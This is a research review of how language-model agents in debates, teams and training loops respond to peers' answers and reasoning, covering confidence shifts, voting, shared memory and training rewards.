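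Confidence in winning a debate is also different from confidence that a policy is good. If two debaters each put their chance of winning at 80%, at least one is overconfident, but Prasad and Nguyen couldn't check which, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

Prompting models to consider why their opponent might win helped limit the rise in their confidence to about 3 points during the debate.

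Debates about questions with right answers can distort confidence too. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and a model that defended its answer against criticism didn't become less confident in it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that debate made confidence less useful as a guide to accuracy. On one test, a Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones after correcting itself alone, but after debate the gap was only 1.4 points.

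### Why some agents yield and others dig in

An experiment at Google DeepMind and University College London found both tendencies in the same model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a given city's latitude. They then told it another model's answer and accuracy, and let it answer again. The prompt showed Gemma's first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

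When the other model disagreed, Gemma switched answers 85% of the time if its own first answer was hidden, but only 39% if that answer was visible. Gemma wasn't merely copying the visible answer, because in a simple test with even and odd numbers it usually abandoned a wrong answer that the researchers had planted as its own. The drop in switching also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, which fits Batra and colleagues' result with swapped labels.

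With its own answer hidden, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and another model that is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

So the model should keep its answer. But Kumaran and colleagues found that when another model disagreed, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should. A fall that large would take this model's confidence to about 36%, and it would switch answers. When the other model agreed, Gemma's confidence changed by close to the right amount.

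An agent in a debate therefore has two opposing biases, and the set-up affects which is stronger. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, agents tried to answer hard questions correctly, and up to four peers might disagree with them. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, each model faced one opponent and had to argue for the same side throughout. Its own speeches made up about half of what it read, and nobody asked it whether the policy was a good idea.

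But agents can also stick to their answers without being assigned a side. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, discuss 50 survey questions, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Depending on the group, agents kept their first choice in 92% to 97% of cases. When Qian secretly instructed one agent to oppose another, the opposed agent changed its choice 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in ordinary discussions.

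Seeing its own answer seems to have affected the agent here as well. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 46% before answering and 93% once its answer was in the prompt. Its agreement softened slightly after an opposing argument, with its most likely rating of its own earlier statement moving from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. The survey questions have no right answers, so the study shows how firmly agents hold their positions but not whether they should be more willing to change them.

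### Tests on stronger models

GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and the three models that Batra and colleagues studied are small. Hao and colleagues' results for other models vary considerably. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, so they had little to debate. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers on reflection but only 48% after seeing its peers' answers, which suggests that seeing those answers made it less likely to change its own.

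In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) analysed 6,925 debates, each among three copies of one model, across 14 models of very different ability. Debate turned a right majority into a wrong one in 253 cases and corrected a wrong majority in more than 800. Keeping the first vote every time would therefore have lost more right answers than it saved. These totals don't show how many corrections the agents would have made if each had reflected alone.

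Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, about 70% and 73%, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet only 2.2%. So stronger models didn't avoid errors simply by revising their answers less often. Sonnet may be better at telling good arguments from bad ones. It may also have started with more unanimous groups, which are harder to overturn.

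Li and colleagues also ran eleven tests with models in reasoning mode, where they work through a problem at length before answering. Debate still produced corrections and new errors in every test. Agents that debated ended up with more right answers than agents that revised their answers privately. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found a tie between reflection and full reasoning with GPT-4o. The difference suggests that more capable agents can learn things from their peers that they wouldn't find by reconsidering alone. The debaters saw answers and reasoning together, so either could have helped.

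Nearly all the accuracy tests in these studies used multiple-choice questions. A peer's answer to such a question is always one of a few options the agent has already considered, so the letter alone can be enough to make the agent reconsider. In open-ended work such as programming, an agent may need its peer's reasoning to understand what the peer is proposing.

Most of the agents were also identical copies with the same knowledge and many of the same blind spots, so they had little new to tell each other. In one of the few cases where an agent in Qian's study changed its choice, a peer had pointed out the ordinary meaning of the survey question, which the agent had missed. Mixing models from different companies changed how much the agents said they disagreed, but they still rarely changed their answers. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead, so that each agent's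 reasoning contains something the others lack.

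## When teams of AI agents gain from one another's reasoning

Some researchers suspect that most debates between language models achieve no more than a vote would. According to *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li tested this in *Debate or Vote* (2025) on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They found that a majority vote on the agents' first answers accounted for most of the gains others had credited to debate. They also concluded from a theoretical analysis that debate alone doesn't improve expected correctness, the average chance that an agent is right.

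### Why debate alone may not help

A simple model shows how debate can fail to help. Suppose 60% of the agents in a large group are right. In each round, every agent reads one randomly chosen peer and adopts that peer's answer, however good or bad the argument for it. The shares of the group that change are:

wrong to right: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

right to wrong: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The gains and losses cancel, so on average 60% of the agents are still right after any number of rounds. A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is a martingale. The vote can still get worse, because the agents' errors become more alike.

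This result depends on the assumption that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. If agents accept 80% of the right answers they read and 30% of the wrong ones, 19.2% of all agents switch from wrong to right and 7.2% switch from right to wrong, so the share who are right rises from 60% to 72% in one round. Agents who follow the majority also break the assumption. They become more accurate if the majority is usually right, but a vote on the first answers would have given the group the same benefit without debate.

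*The Cost of Consensus* tested debate on small models, using teams of ten identical agents. Each agent answered, revised its answer twice, and then voted. The table shows how often the team's final vote was right on hard questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| What agents saw before revising | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own previous answer | 66.7% | 65.3% | 47.7% |
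| Peers' answers and rationales | 60.7% | 62.0% | 45.0% |
| Rationales for unrelated questions | 65.0% | 65.3% | 43.7% |

Agents that corrected themselves alone did better than agents that debated, though the difference on Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used almost three times as many tokens on Qwen.

When Qwen agents debated, 18.9% of those with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and 12.9% of those with the right answer abandoned it. Because about 60% of the agents were right, the gain was about 0.4 × 18.9, or 7.6 percentage points, and the loss was about 0.6 × 12.9, or 7.7 points. That is very close to the balance in the simple model, and it explains the poor result without assuming that the vote caused it. The paper instead treats the debate as constructive and attributes the poor result to the vote.

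The vote discarded some correct answers, since at least one of the ten Qwen agents ended up with the right answer on 74.3% of questions. The experiment was also a weak test of full reasoning, because the researchers asked for brief rationales and cut each one to about 140 tokens before showing it to the other agents.

### Relevant reasons or just more text

For Qwen, rationales about unrelated questions did less harm than rationales about the question being answered. The same was true on hard arithmetic problems, where teams scored 63.2% after reading unrelated rationales and 58.8% after debating. Unrelated rationales may still contain useful methods, such as a way of laying out a calculation. But if peers' arguments had helped agents find mistakes, relevant rationales should have led to higher scores than unrelated ones.

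*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) tested the content of rationales more directly. Six copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question over 20 rounds, meeting in pairs and remembering up to three recent exchanges. In one condition, agents chose an answer and then wrote a rationale for it. In another, they wrote the rationale first. The third condition also put the rationale first, but the researchers shuffled the rationales so that each appeared with an answer it wasn't written for. The table gives results for 100 questions about which the model was especially uncertain.

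| Rationales that agents exchanged | Agents right at the end | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written after answering | 36.6% | 20.8% | 28.3% |
| Written before answering | 43.0% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Written before answering, then shuffled | 42.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |

Shuffling the rationales hardly affected accuracy, but it reduced agreement on both right and wrong answers by about four percentage points. So agents were more likely to adopt an answer when its rationale matched it, whether or not the answer was correct. Whether agents wrote the rationale before or after answering made a larger difference. That difference may come from the agents' own thinking, because an agent that reasons first can improve its answer even if nobody reads the reasoning.

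On 295 easier science questions, agents with shuffled rationales did slightly better than the rest. These results all come from one small model and a single random seed, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, they show that an improvement after agents exchange text isn't enough evidence that the reasons in the text helped.

### How a team can beat all its members

Pappu and colleagues built teams in which agents could combine parts of an argument that none of them had in full. Their first team consisted of OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose these old models because stronger ones already solve most of the test problems.

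The team first practised on 15 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. After each attempt, o3-mini read the team's conversation, looked for what had gone wrong and proposed new ways to organise the work, such as assigning one member to check the others. When the team solved the original problem with a new strategy, the researchers tried that strategy on five other practice problems. They kept ten strategies and made no further changes to them.

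One of the ten deals with DeepSeek's unusual derivations, which sometimes covered cases the others had missed but often contained mistakes. All three members write out their derivations and mark the steps where they differ. Then o3-mini and Claude recalculate the disputed steps without DeepSeek in the conversation, and the team keeps whatever those two models can confirm.

The team runs all ten strategies on each new problem. Each strategy produces an answer with a short argument that a reader can check step by step, and o3-mini picks the best-supported answer. The table gives average scores on five sets of mathematics and physics problems.

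| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 48.8% |
| Ordinary debate among the three | 52.7% |
| Three copies of o3-mini using the ten strategies | 56.0% |
| o3-mini alone, playing every role | 58.7% |
| Perfect selection among the members' own answers | 59.0% |
| Self-organising team | 66.7% |

Perfect selection counts a problem as solved if any member solved it alone. A team that only chose among those answers could not score higher, so the extra 7.7 points must come from answers that no member had given. Some of these may be luck, since the team had ten attempts at each problem and perfect selection had only one from each member. The fairer comparison is with o3-mini playing every role, which used about as much computation as the team but scored eight points lower. Three copies of o3-mini did even worse, so having different models seems to have mattered.

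On one problem from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, all three models on the team began with wrong answers. o3-mini had found the central idea, a quantity that never changes, and a way to use it to count the possibilities, but had miscounted. DeepSeek corrected the count, Claude checked the correction, and the team gave the right answer, 3840. This is the clearest case in these experiments of full reasoning achieving something that answers couldn't, since exchanging only answers would have given the team three wrong numbers to work from. Over all the problems from that tournament, though, the team only matched the score of o3-mini playing every role.

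### Recognising the right answer

A second team of Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4.1 answered questions about science, general knowledge and logic. It averaged 72.8%, barely more than the 72.1% that Gemini scored when it played every role, and well below the 79.6% for perfect selection. The team had trouble recognizing right answers. At least one of its candidate answers was right on 87.9% of the questions, but it picked a right one in about 83% of those cases, compared with about 89% for the mathematics team.

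Pappu and colleagues suspected that this depends on how demonstrable a problem is, in the sense psychologists use for human groups. To measure demonstrability, they showed ten other models one right and one wrong argument from a team, without saying which was which, and counted how often the models chose the right one. The teams improved most over their best member on the benchmarks where these models chose the right argument most often. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean the two orderings were identical.

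The explanation is plausible, because the simple model of debate also predicts a gain only when right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. But the correlation comes from eight benchmarks, five from the first research team and three from the second, so it may partly reflect differences between the two research teams. Nobody has yet made the same problems easier to check and measured whether teams of agents then gain more.

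### Notes that others treat as facts

In a debate, an argument has to persuade its reader immediately. Many systems instead give agents a shared memory, where an agent may rely on a note that another wrote much earlier. If the note is wrong, the agent reading it may no longer see the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

Zhou (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Shared-State Collaboration in Resource-Constrained Visual Agents*, tested small models that answer questions about images. One question asked roughly how many people strongly favoured the death penalty. The model wrote "27% strongly favor" on the board, then answered 27, when the right answer was 1,379. The note gave a percentage where the question needed a number of people, and the model later treated it as the answer.

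Across 800 questions about charts, Qwen3-VL-4B gave exactly the right answer 13.9% of the time without a board and 8.1% with one. Two agents that shared a board scored 12.0%. When the model had to check each note against the chart before adding it, a single agent with a board scored 13.1%. Checking recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the board still didn't help. Each note could be at most 32 tokens long, which left little room for the reasoning behind a number. Larger models might also misread fewer charts.

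The model that wrote the bad notes also checked them. In a sample of 100 notes, 92% of those it accepted were sound, although it rejected about a third of the sound ones. This resembles Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory of human reasoning, which holds that people are better at evaluating others' arguments than at producing their own. But a language model could be better at checking than at writing for quite different reasons, and here it was checking its own notes rather than a peer's.

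### A record of dead ends

Shared memory worked much better in *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), where agents searched the web to answer difficult questions. When an agent's working memory fills up, a separate model condenses its latest work into a note on what the agent has established, tried and ruled out. Teammates can read the note and ask for details from the original record.

Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 71.2% of questions correctly with this system. Two copies that searched separately, under a planner that combined their results, scored 59.0%, and a single agent scored 56.2%. The shared memory had an advantage in this comparison because Hu and colleagues had trained its note-writing model for the task. An agent could also benefit from having its own history condensed, even without teammates. But when the researchers added more copies of another model, the average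 member became more accurate until the team had about five, so agents do seem to have learned from each other's notes.

In one case, a team of three agents had to find the year in which a certain shop in 19th-century Shanghai opened. One agent asked for a teammate's record and received a list of six shops with the reason for doubting each, such as "1900, too late", and a note that the right shop was still unidentified. The agent checked the strongest remaining candidate, which also failed, and then followed a lead about foreign cloth that its teammate had noticed but not pursued. It found a paper naming a shop founded in 1853, the correct year. Its teammates never found that shop and ended with the answers 1885 and 1848.

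The teammate's answer alone would have been useless, because the teammate didn't have the right answer. The agent benefited from the teammate's reasons for rejecting answers, which people and models often leave out when they explain a conclusion.

The same system failed on a question about a historic building that had to satisfy eight conditions. The right answer was Fort Henry, but the team chose a prison building in Sugar Land, Texas. The team had recorded in its shared notes that the city had too few people and the nearby university had too few students, and had concluded in one note that the building probably didn't fit. It had also noted that this was the only building it had found that matched an unusual clue about somebody's father. An agent then searched the memory for a similar building, found none, took this as support for the prison building, and submitted it with 65% confidence.

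So the team had already shared the evidence against its answer. Hu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, marking each candidate as active or ruled out and blocking any final answer that has failed a firm requirement. This rule would have stopped the Sugar Land answer, but it could also block the right answer if an agent had wrongly ruled it out.

Giving agents more to read didn't reliably help either. Teams of two agents got 58% of questions right when each agent had a memory budget of 32,000 tokens, but 36% when each had 128,000. The researchers think that old and irrelevant material crowded out useful material. This is another reason to circulate short notes and keep the full record available for when it's needed.

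### When agents choose to communicate

The designers of all these systems decided that agents would share. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) left that choice to the agents in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden formulas. Each agent could try a limited number of inputs per formula and see the outputs. The prompt mentioned a message board but didn't mention other agents or tell the agent to use the board.

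In the main test, each of the five agents had the same eight formulas and could try eight inputs per formula. An agent working alone therefore had eight observations of a formula, while a team that pooled its data could have 40. Perfect predictions scored 1, and always guessing the average scored 0.5.

Three of the 13 models improved substantially when they had the board. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.629 to 0.943, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.113, and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.104. Models that did well alone tended to post more, but posting didn't always help. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mostly posted summaries after it had solved the problems, often too late for its peers to use them. Three other Claude models posted nothing.

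Timing may explain why Argon gained so much more than Astra. In one run, Astra's agents didn't share their results until they had used seven of their eight tries on each formula, which left little room to plan together. On the same formulas, an Argon agent asked the others early on to save their tries. They waited until the team had found out which inputs mattered, then divided up the remaining tries. One agent worked out which inputs affected each other, two built models from this, and another combined their work with everyone's data.

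Eichhorn and colleagues expected agents to behave like people and other animals, which rely more on others when learning alone is difficult and when others face the same problem. In further tests on five models, the second prediction held up well. All four models that communicated posted more when their agents had formulas in common. With 16 tries per formula, Sol's agents posted about the same number of messages before reading one from a peer, whether or not they had any formulas in common. After that, they posted about 32 more per run if they had all their formulas in common and eight more if they had none. They apparently kept posting once they saw that a peer's data was useful.

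The results supported the first prediction less well. Some models posted most when they had few tries, but Sol and Astra posted most with eight or 16. With only four tries, when they needed help most, they tended to ask for general advice and rarely for specific data, and gained little. With 32 tries, the benefits of the board largely disappeared because agents could manage alone.

Agents sometimes communicated without a board. When the researchers left a note in a shared folder from an invented agent asking for data, Sol and Astra wrote messages there in every run with four or eight tries. Some Fable agents judged the request irrelevant or untrustworthy and ignored it. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

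### What useful exchanges have in common

The most broadly supported condition for a useful exchange is that the agents have different information or skills. Agents on the message board gained when each had observations that the others lacked, and the mathematics team did better than three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies. In *AgentFugue*, every member of a mixed team became more accurate, and the weaker models gained most.

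But agents based on different models don't always learn from each other. Saab and Abdallah also ran a game in which agents earned points for choosing the same made-up word as their partner. In one mixed group, agents based on the model Yi adopted a word from another kind of model at most 3% of the time after seeing it, and the others adopted Yi's words at most 6% of the time. Yet groups made up only of Yi agents usually agreed. The agents didn't exchange reasons, though doing so might have helped them coordinate.

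Some experimental evidence supports the value of checkable steps. Zhou changed only whether the model checked its notes, and checking recovered most of the lost accuracy. The evidence for recording failed attempts is weaker. The Shanghai search shows how such a record can help, but nobody compared teams whose notes included rejected candidates with teams whose notes left them out. Rerunning the same searches with those candidates deleted from the shared memory would test this directly.

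## What training loops teach when models see one another's reasoning

When an ordinary debate ends, the program clears the prompt, so the model keeps nothing from its peers' arguments. In a training loop, a program scores the model's responses and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Habits the model learns this way, such as checking a peer's arithmetic or attacking whatever a peer says, persist on later questions, even when it works alone.

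Which habit it picks up depends largely on how the program scores it.

### A reward for winning and a reward for being right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a program assigns an agent one of them to defend. After reading its opponent's case, the agent gives its assigned answer a 40% chance of being right. If it keeps defending that answer, it expects to persuade the judge 55% of the time. It earns 1 if it persuades the judge and 0 if it fails or switches sides.

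| What the agent does | Expected reward for winning | Expected reward for a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defends its assigned answer | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Switches to the other answer | 0 | 0.60 |

Over many such questions, an agent rewarded for winning learns to defend answers that are probably wrong, while one rewarded for a correct final answer learns to switch away from them.

Now suppose the opponent adds an excellent argument. The agent's confidence in its own answer falls from 40% to 10%, and its chance of persuading the judge falls to 45%. Switching answers now has an expected reward of 0.90 for an agent rewarded for being right, so it benefits from understanding the argument. An agent rewarded for winning should still defend its answer, and can usefully learn only how to reply to the argument.

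A better judge doesn't remove this incentive. If the judge picks the right answer 77% of the time, the agent should expect to win 0.4 × 0.77 + 0.6 × 0.23, or about 45% of its debates, which is still better than losing for certain. But the judge affects which speeches earn the most reward. If good evidence persuades the judge, training will produce speeches with more evidence, and anyone who reads the debate may benefit.

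Rewarding correct answers also has a weakness, because an agent that gets the right answer by copying the majority receives the same reward as one that finds the mistake in a peer's reasoning.

### Training debaters to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) rewarded models for winning debates. Two copies of Llama-3-8B read a short story and a question about it, and each had to defend one answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Both debaters wrote an opening speech, read each other's, and wrote a second one. The judge then rated its confidence in each answer.

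The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in that speaker's side, whether or not that side was correct. At each turn, the program had the model write two versions of its speech, played out the rest of the debate after each, and trained the model to prefer the one that earned the higher reward.

After training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version it had started from. The judge also became about four percentage points more accurate when it read debates between two trained copies. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, which probably helped the judge. Arnesen and colleagues also trained the model as an adviser with no opponent. This made the model more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate, and nearly all the quotes in the adviser's second speech repeated those in its first.

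The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading speeches from two advisers on opposite sides who had never seen each other's arguments, and 68% after hearing from only one adviser. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, helped the judge as much as two-round ones. In one transcript, both trained debaters open their second speech by claiming that the other has misinterpreted a character's words, which looks more like a stock phrase than a considered reply.

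These figures measure what the judge learned. Arnesen and colleagues didn't test whether the debaters got better at answering questions about stories, so their experiment can't show whether a debater trained to win learns anything from its opponent's reasoning besides how to beat it.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

Two later designs keep the exchange of reasoning but replace the judge with an answer key. In the first, *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The program takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, shows the model both in full, and asks for a final answer. All solutions, before and after this step, earn +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The program shuffles the two solutions so the model can't just learn to pick the first.

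Liu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, in which the model earned the same rewards but always worked alone. They then had five copies of each trained model answer, vote, debate for one round and vote again. The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics tests.

| Training | One attempt, alone | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always alone | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
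| With pairs of its own solutions | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate slightly hurt the model that had always trained alone and helped the other model by almost five points. The other model also did better on its own, so what it had learned was useful even without debate. Some of this improvement may come from extra practice, because the new method adds eight scored solutions to the eight each problem already gets.

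Liu and colleagues explain the result by extending the theory in which debate alone leaves agents no more accurate on average. They treat an agent's belief as a tally of votes. Suppose an agent has ten votes, six of them for the right answer. It reads four peers, who are right 60% of the time on average, and adds 2.4 votes for the right answer and 1.6 for wrong ones. It then examines the arguments and adds two votes of its own. If it can't tell good arguments from bad, it splits these as it would have anyway, with 1.2 for the right answer:

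(6 + 2.4 + 1.2) / 16 = 60%

If training has made it a better critic, it might give 1.6 of its two votes to the right answer:

(6 + 2.4 + 1.6) / 16 = 62.5%

The gain shrinks in later rounds because the tally keeps growing. Meanwhile, the agents read more and more of the same text, and their errors become more alike. On three of the four tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

The second design seems at first to reward agents for beating their peers. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained "critics" that read three peers' full answers before giving their own. Apart from a small bonus for brevity, a critic's score is:

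2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0, minus the share of peers who are right)

A critic that is right when all three peers are wrong scores 2. If two of the three peers are right, the critic scores 0.67 for being right and −1.33 for being wrong. But whatever the peers answer, a critic always scores two points more for being right than for being wrong, so it never gains by rejecting a correct peer.

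This training raised a small model's accuracy on five mathematics tests from 39.9% to 41.9%. When Pulici and colleagues rewarded critics simply for being right, instead of comparing them with their peers, accuracy was 0.8 points lower. That difference could be chance, so there is little sign that the comparison helps.

### Learning from what the group agreed on

A group without an answer key needs some other way to decide which reasoning to learn from. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the group's own vote. Three copies of a model, called "generation agents", answered 500 questions. Three other copies, the critics, then read summaries of those answers and wrote new answers. The majority answer in the last round counted as correct.

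The program then trained each agent separately. Each generation agent trained on its own first answers that matched the final vote. Each critic trained on exchanges in which it ended up giving the answer that won the vote, including some in which it had started with a different answer. So the critics practised revising their answers after reading their peers, and no agent learned to copy a peer's text.

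The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics problems after one cycle of training. In the middle row, all the debaters are copies of one trained model.

| | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without training | 55.7% | 53.4% | 18.2% | 51.6% |
| One model trained, then copied | 56.8% | 56.8% | 19.2% | 52.4% |
| Agents trained separately | 60.6% | 58.8% | 22.5% | 57.4% |

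The margin of error is about two points either way, but training the agents separately did best with all four models. The Mistral result is surprising because a vote among its untrained agents was right on only 18% of test problems. If the training problems were about as hard, the vote would have marked a wrong answer as correct on roughly four out of five of them. The agents may have improved anyway because they agree on the right answer more often than on any particular wrong one, so the vote still filtered out many bad solutions.

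Repeating the cycle made the difference clearer. Over five cycles, Phi-3's separately trained agents improved from 58.8% to 66.0%, and Mistral's from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single model trained on the group's output stopped improving after one cycle and then got worse.

Subramaniam and colleagues think the single model failed because its responses became too similar. Their measures of variety included how many agents' answers differed from the final vote, how much their solutions varied in wording, and the probability one agent assigned to another's response. Variety held steady or grew among the separately trained agents but fell sharply in the single model. Making the single model's output more random didn't close the gap in accuracy.

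This is direct evidence that a training loop can preserve variety while its agents read each other's work. It is weaker evidence that variety caused the improvement, because variety and performance both changed over the same cycles. Agents can also word their solutions differently and still make the same mistakes, and voting helps only if their errors differ.

### Learning when to be persuaded

Training can also directly teach models when to change their answers. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), two small models answered a trivia question separately, then discussed it for up to four turns. At each turn, the program produced several alternative replies, creating a tree of possible conversations. Some replies tried to persuade by logic, emotion or a show of authority, and others followed instructions to give way or resist.

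A reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus the points earned by the replies that followed from it. A reply without a right answer could therefore score 2 if it led to two right answers later. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message, using equal numbers of cases where the model should give way and cases where it should resist. They also trained versions on only one kind of case. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B did on new conversations.

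| Training | Kept a right answer against a wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer for the right one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only giving way | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The model trained only to resist became almost impossible to correct. It wasn't even good at keeping right answers, partly because in some training runs it stopped answering questions at all. A test of stubbornness alone would have missed how hard it was to correct, because the model adopted false claims backed by logical arguments only 15% of the time, compared with 23% for the model with balanced training and 61% for the original.

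Balanced training also helped when models worked as a team. When the original 70B model discussed trivia with a much weaker one, the team's accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which answered first, because the weaker model often persuaded the stronger one to abandon a right answer. With balanced training, the gap shrank to about two points.

The models may have learned less about arguments than these results suggest. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what predicted whether a smaller model would switch answers after balanced training. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative mattered, but how confident each speaker sounded made no clear difference. The model had apparently learned to compare the two answers and choose the one it found more plausible.

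In one example, a model was asked who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and it wrongly said nobody. Its partner correctly named Martin Peters, but argued only that the record would not show a goal by Peters if he hadn't scored. The model with balanced training accepted the correction even though the argument was worthless. Testing whether such training teaches models to judge reasoning would require keeping the proposed answer the same and varying the quality of the argument for it.

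### Who gains from an honest argument

In all of these designs, the program scores each agent on its own responses or on what follows from them. A good argument also helps the peer who reads it, but its author may get no reward for that. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model of two debaters to show how this can discourage people from contributing. The study didn't train any AI systems.

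Each debater accepts or rejects several claims, and an argument rules out some combination of views. If a debater accepts p and rejects q, the argument "p, therefore q" forces her to change her mind about one of them. Her payoff at the end is:

w × (number of true beliefs) − (number of changes of mind)

The weight w measures how much she cares about truth. If w is 2.5, one extra true belief outweighs two changes of mind but not three.

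The boldest debaters argue from premises they accept to conclusions they reject, which exposes conflicts in their own views. This eliminates false positions quickly, but it forces people to change their minds repeatedly. Each debater would like others to rule out most of the false positions first, so that she has to revise her views only once.

When debates are fairly long, the outcome depends on w. When w is 2.5, both debaters would do better by engaging, but at least one refuses to debate. At 4.5, one argues boldly while the other makes safer arguments and benefits from the first one's work. At 9.5, both argue boldly and the dilemma disappears.

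However, valuing truth more doesn't always make debaters more accurate. In a narrow range of w, no fixed pair of strategies is stable, so each debater has to mix strategies in proportions that leave the other indifferent between its options. The more one debater values truth, the more often the other must use arguments that hide the truth from the first to maintain that indifference, and the pair becomes less accurate.

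Applying this to AI agents is an inference. A language model may not resist changing its answer, but its reward can still discourage it from helping peers. An agent that earns points only for finishing its own task before a deadline loses time whenever it explains a mistake to a peer.

### One reward for the whole team

A shared reward is one possible remedy. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, all running on the same weights, with a "CEO" that hires specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read any teammate's full work record. After each task, the program computes one score from the team's total result and applies it to everything every agent wrote. An agent that finds a bug in a teammate's code therefore gets the same reward for the fix as the teammate does.

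The share of team runs in which specialists planned or offered to help a teammate rose from about 10% at the start of training to close to 60% by the end. In one run, a specialist that was meant to use a betting model found that the model didn't exist yet, so it asked the teammate building it how the work was going and offered to help. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Average scores on 16 tests outside the training tasks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

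Zarov and colleagues didn't train the same model on the same tasks with individual rewards, so they can't say how much of the change came from sharing the reward. Agents might have learned to offer help under any reward that depended on other agents' work. The 60% also includes plans and offers, whether or not the help was useful.

A shared reward makes it hard to tell which agent deserves the credit. Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time when one agent helps its teammates and 55% when it doesn't. With a pass-or-fail reward, the program would need about 200 runs of each kind just to bring the typical random error in measuring that difference down to five points. With fewer runs, an idle agent on a lucky team will often score higher than a helpful one on an unlucky team. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of runs to make the method work.

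The agents' co-operation also didn't carry over reliably to new situations. In one game, eight agents could each take a guaranteed payoff of four tokens or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to join in. The share who tried fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. Their reasoning showed growing worry that the others wouldn't join, but it didn't become more selfish. In another game, agents could contribute to a common fund. Without punishment, contributions rose to 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31%, and ended at about half. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed above 90% throughout.

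### Full responses, summaries or answers

In Subramaniam and colleagues' training loop, agents normally read summaries of each other's responses, but in one version they read the full responses. Summaries led to higher scores with all four models on all three sets of mathematics problems, by 2.3 to 8.9 points on the competition problems. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but all of them favor summaries.

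This may be because these older models handled long prompts poorly. The comparison also doesn't show whether summaries improved the training or just made the final debate easier to follow.

Length can be a problem for newer models too. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of agents to seven, the agents' full solutions no longer fitted in the prompt. The researchers had to lower the length limit, which cut some solutions off, and they blame this for lower scores on some tests. Pulici and colleagues kept full responses because three of them fitted easily and a summary would have required another model.

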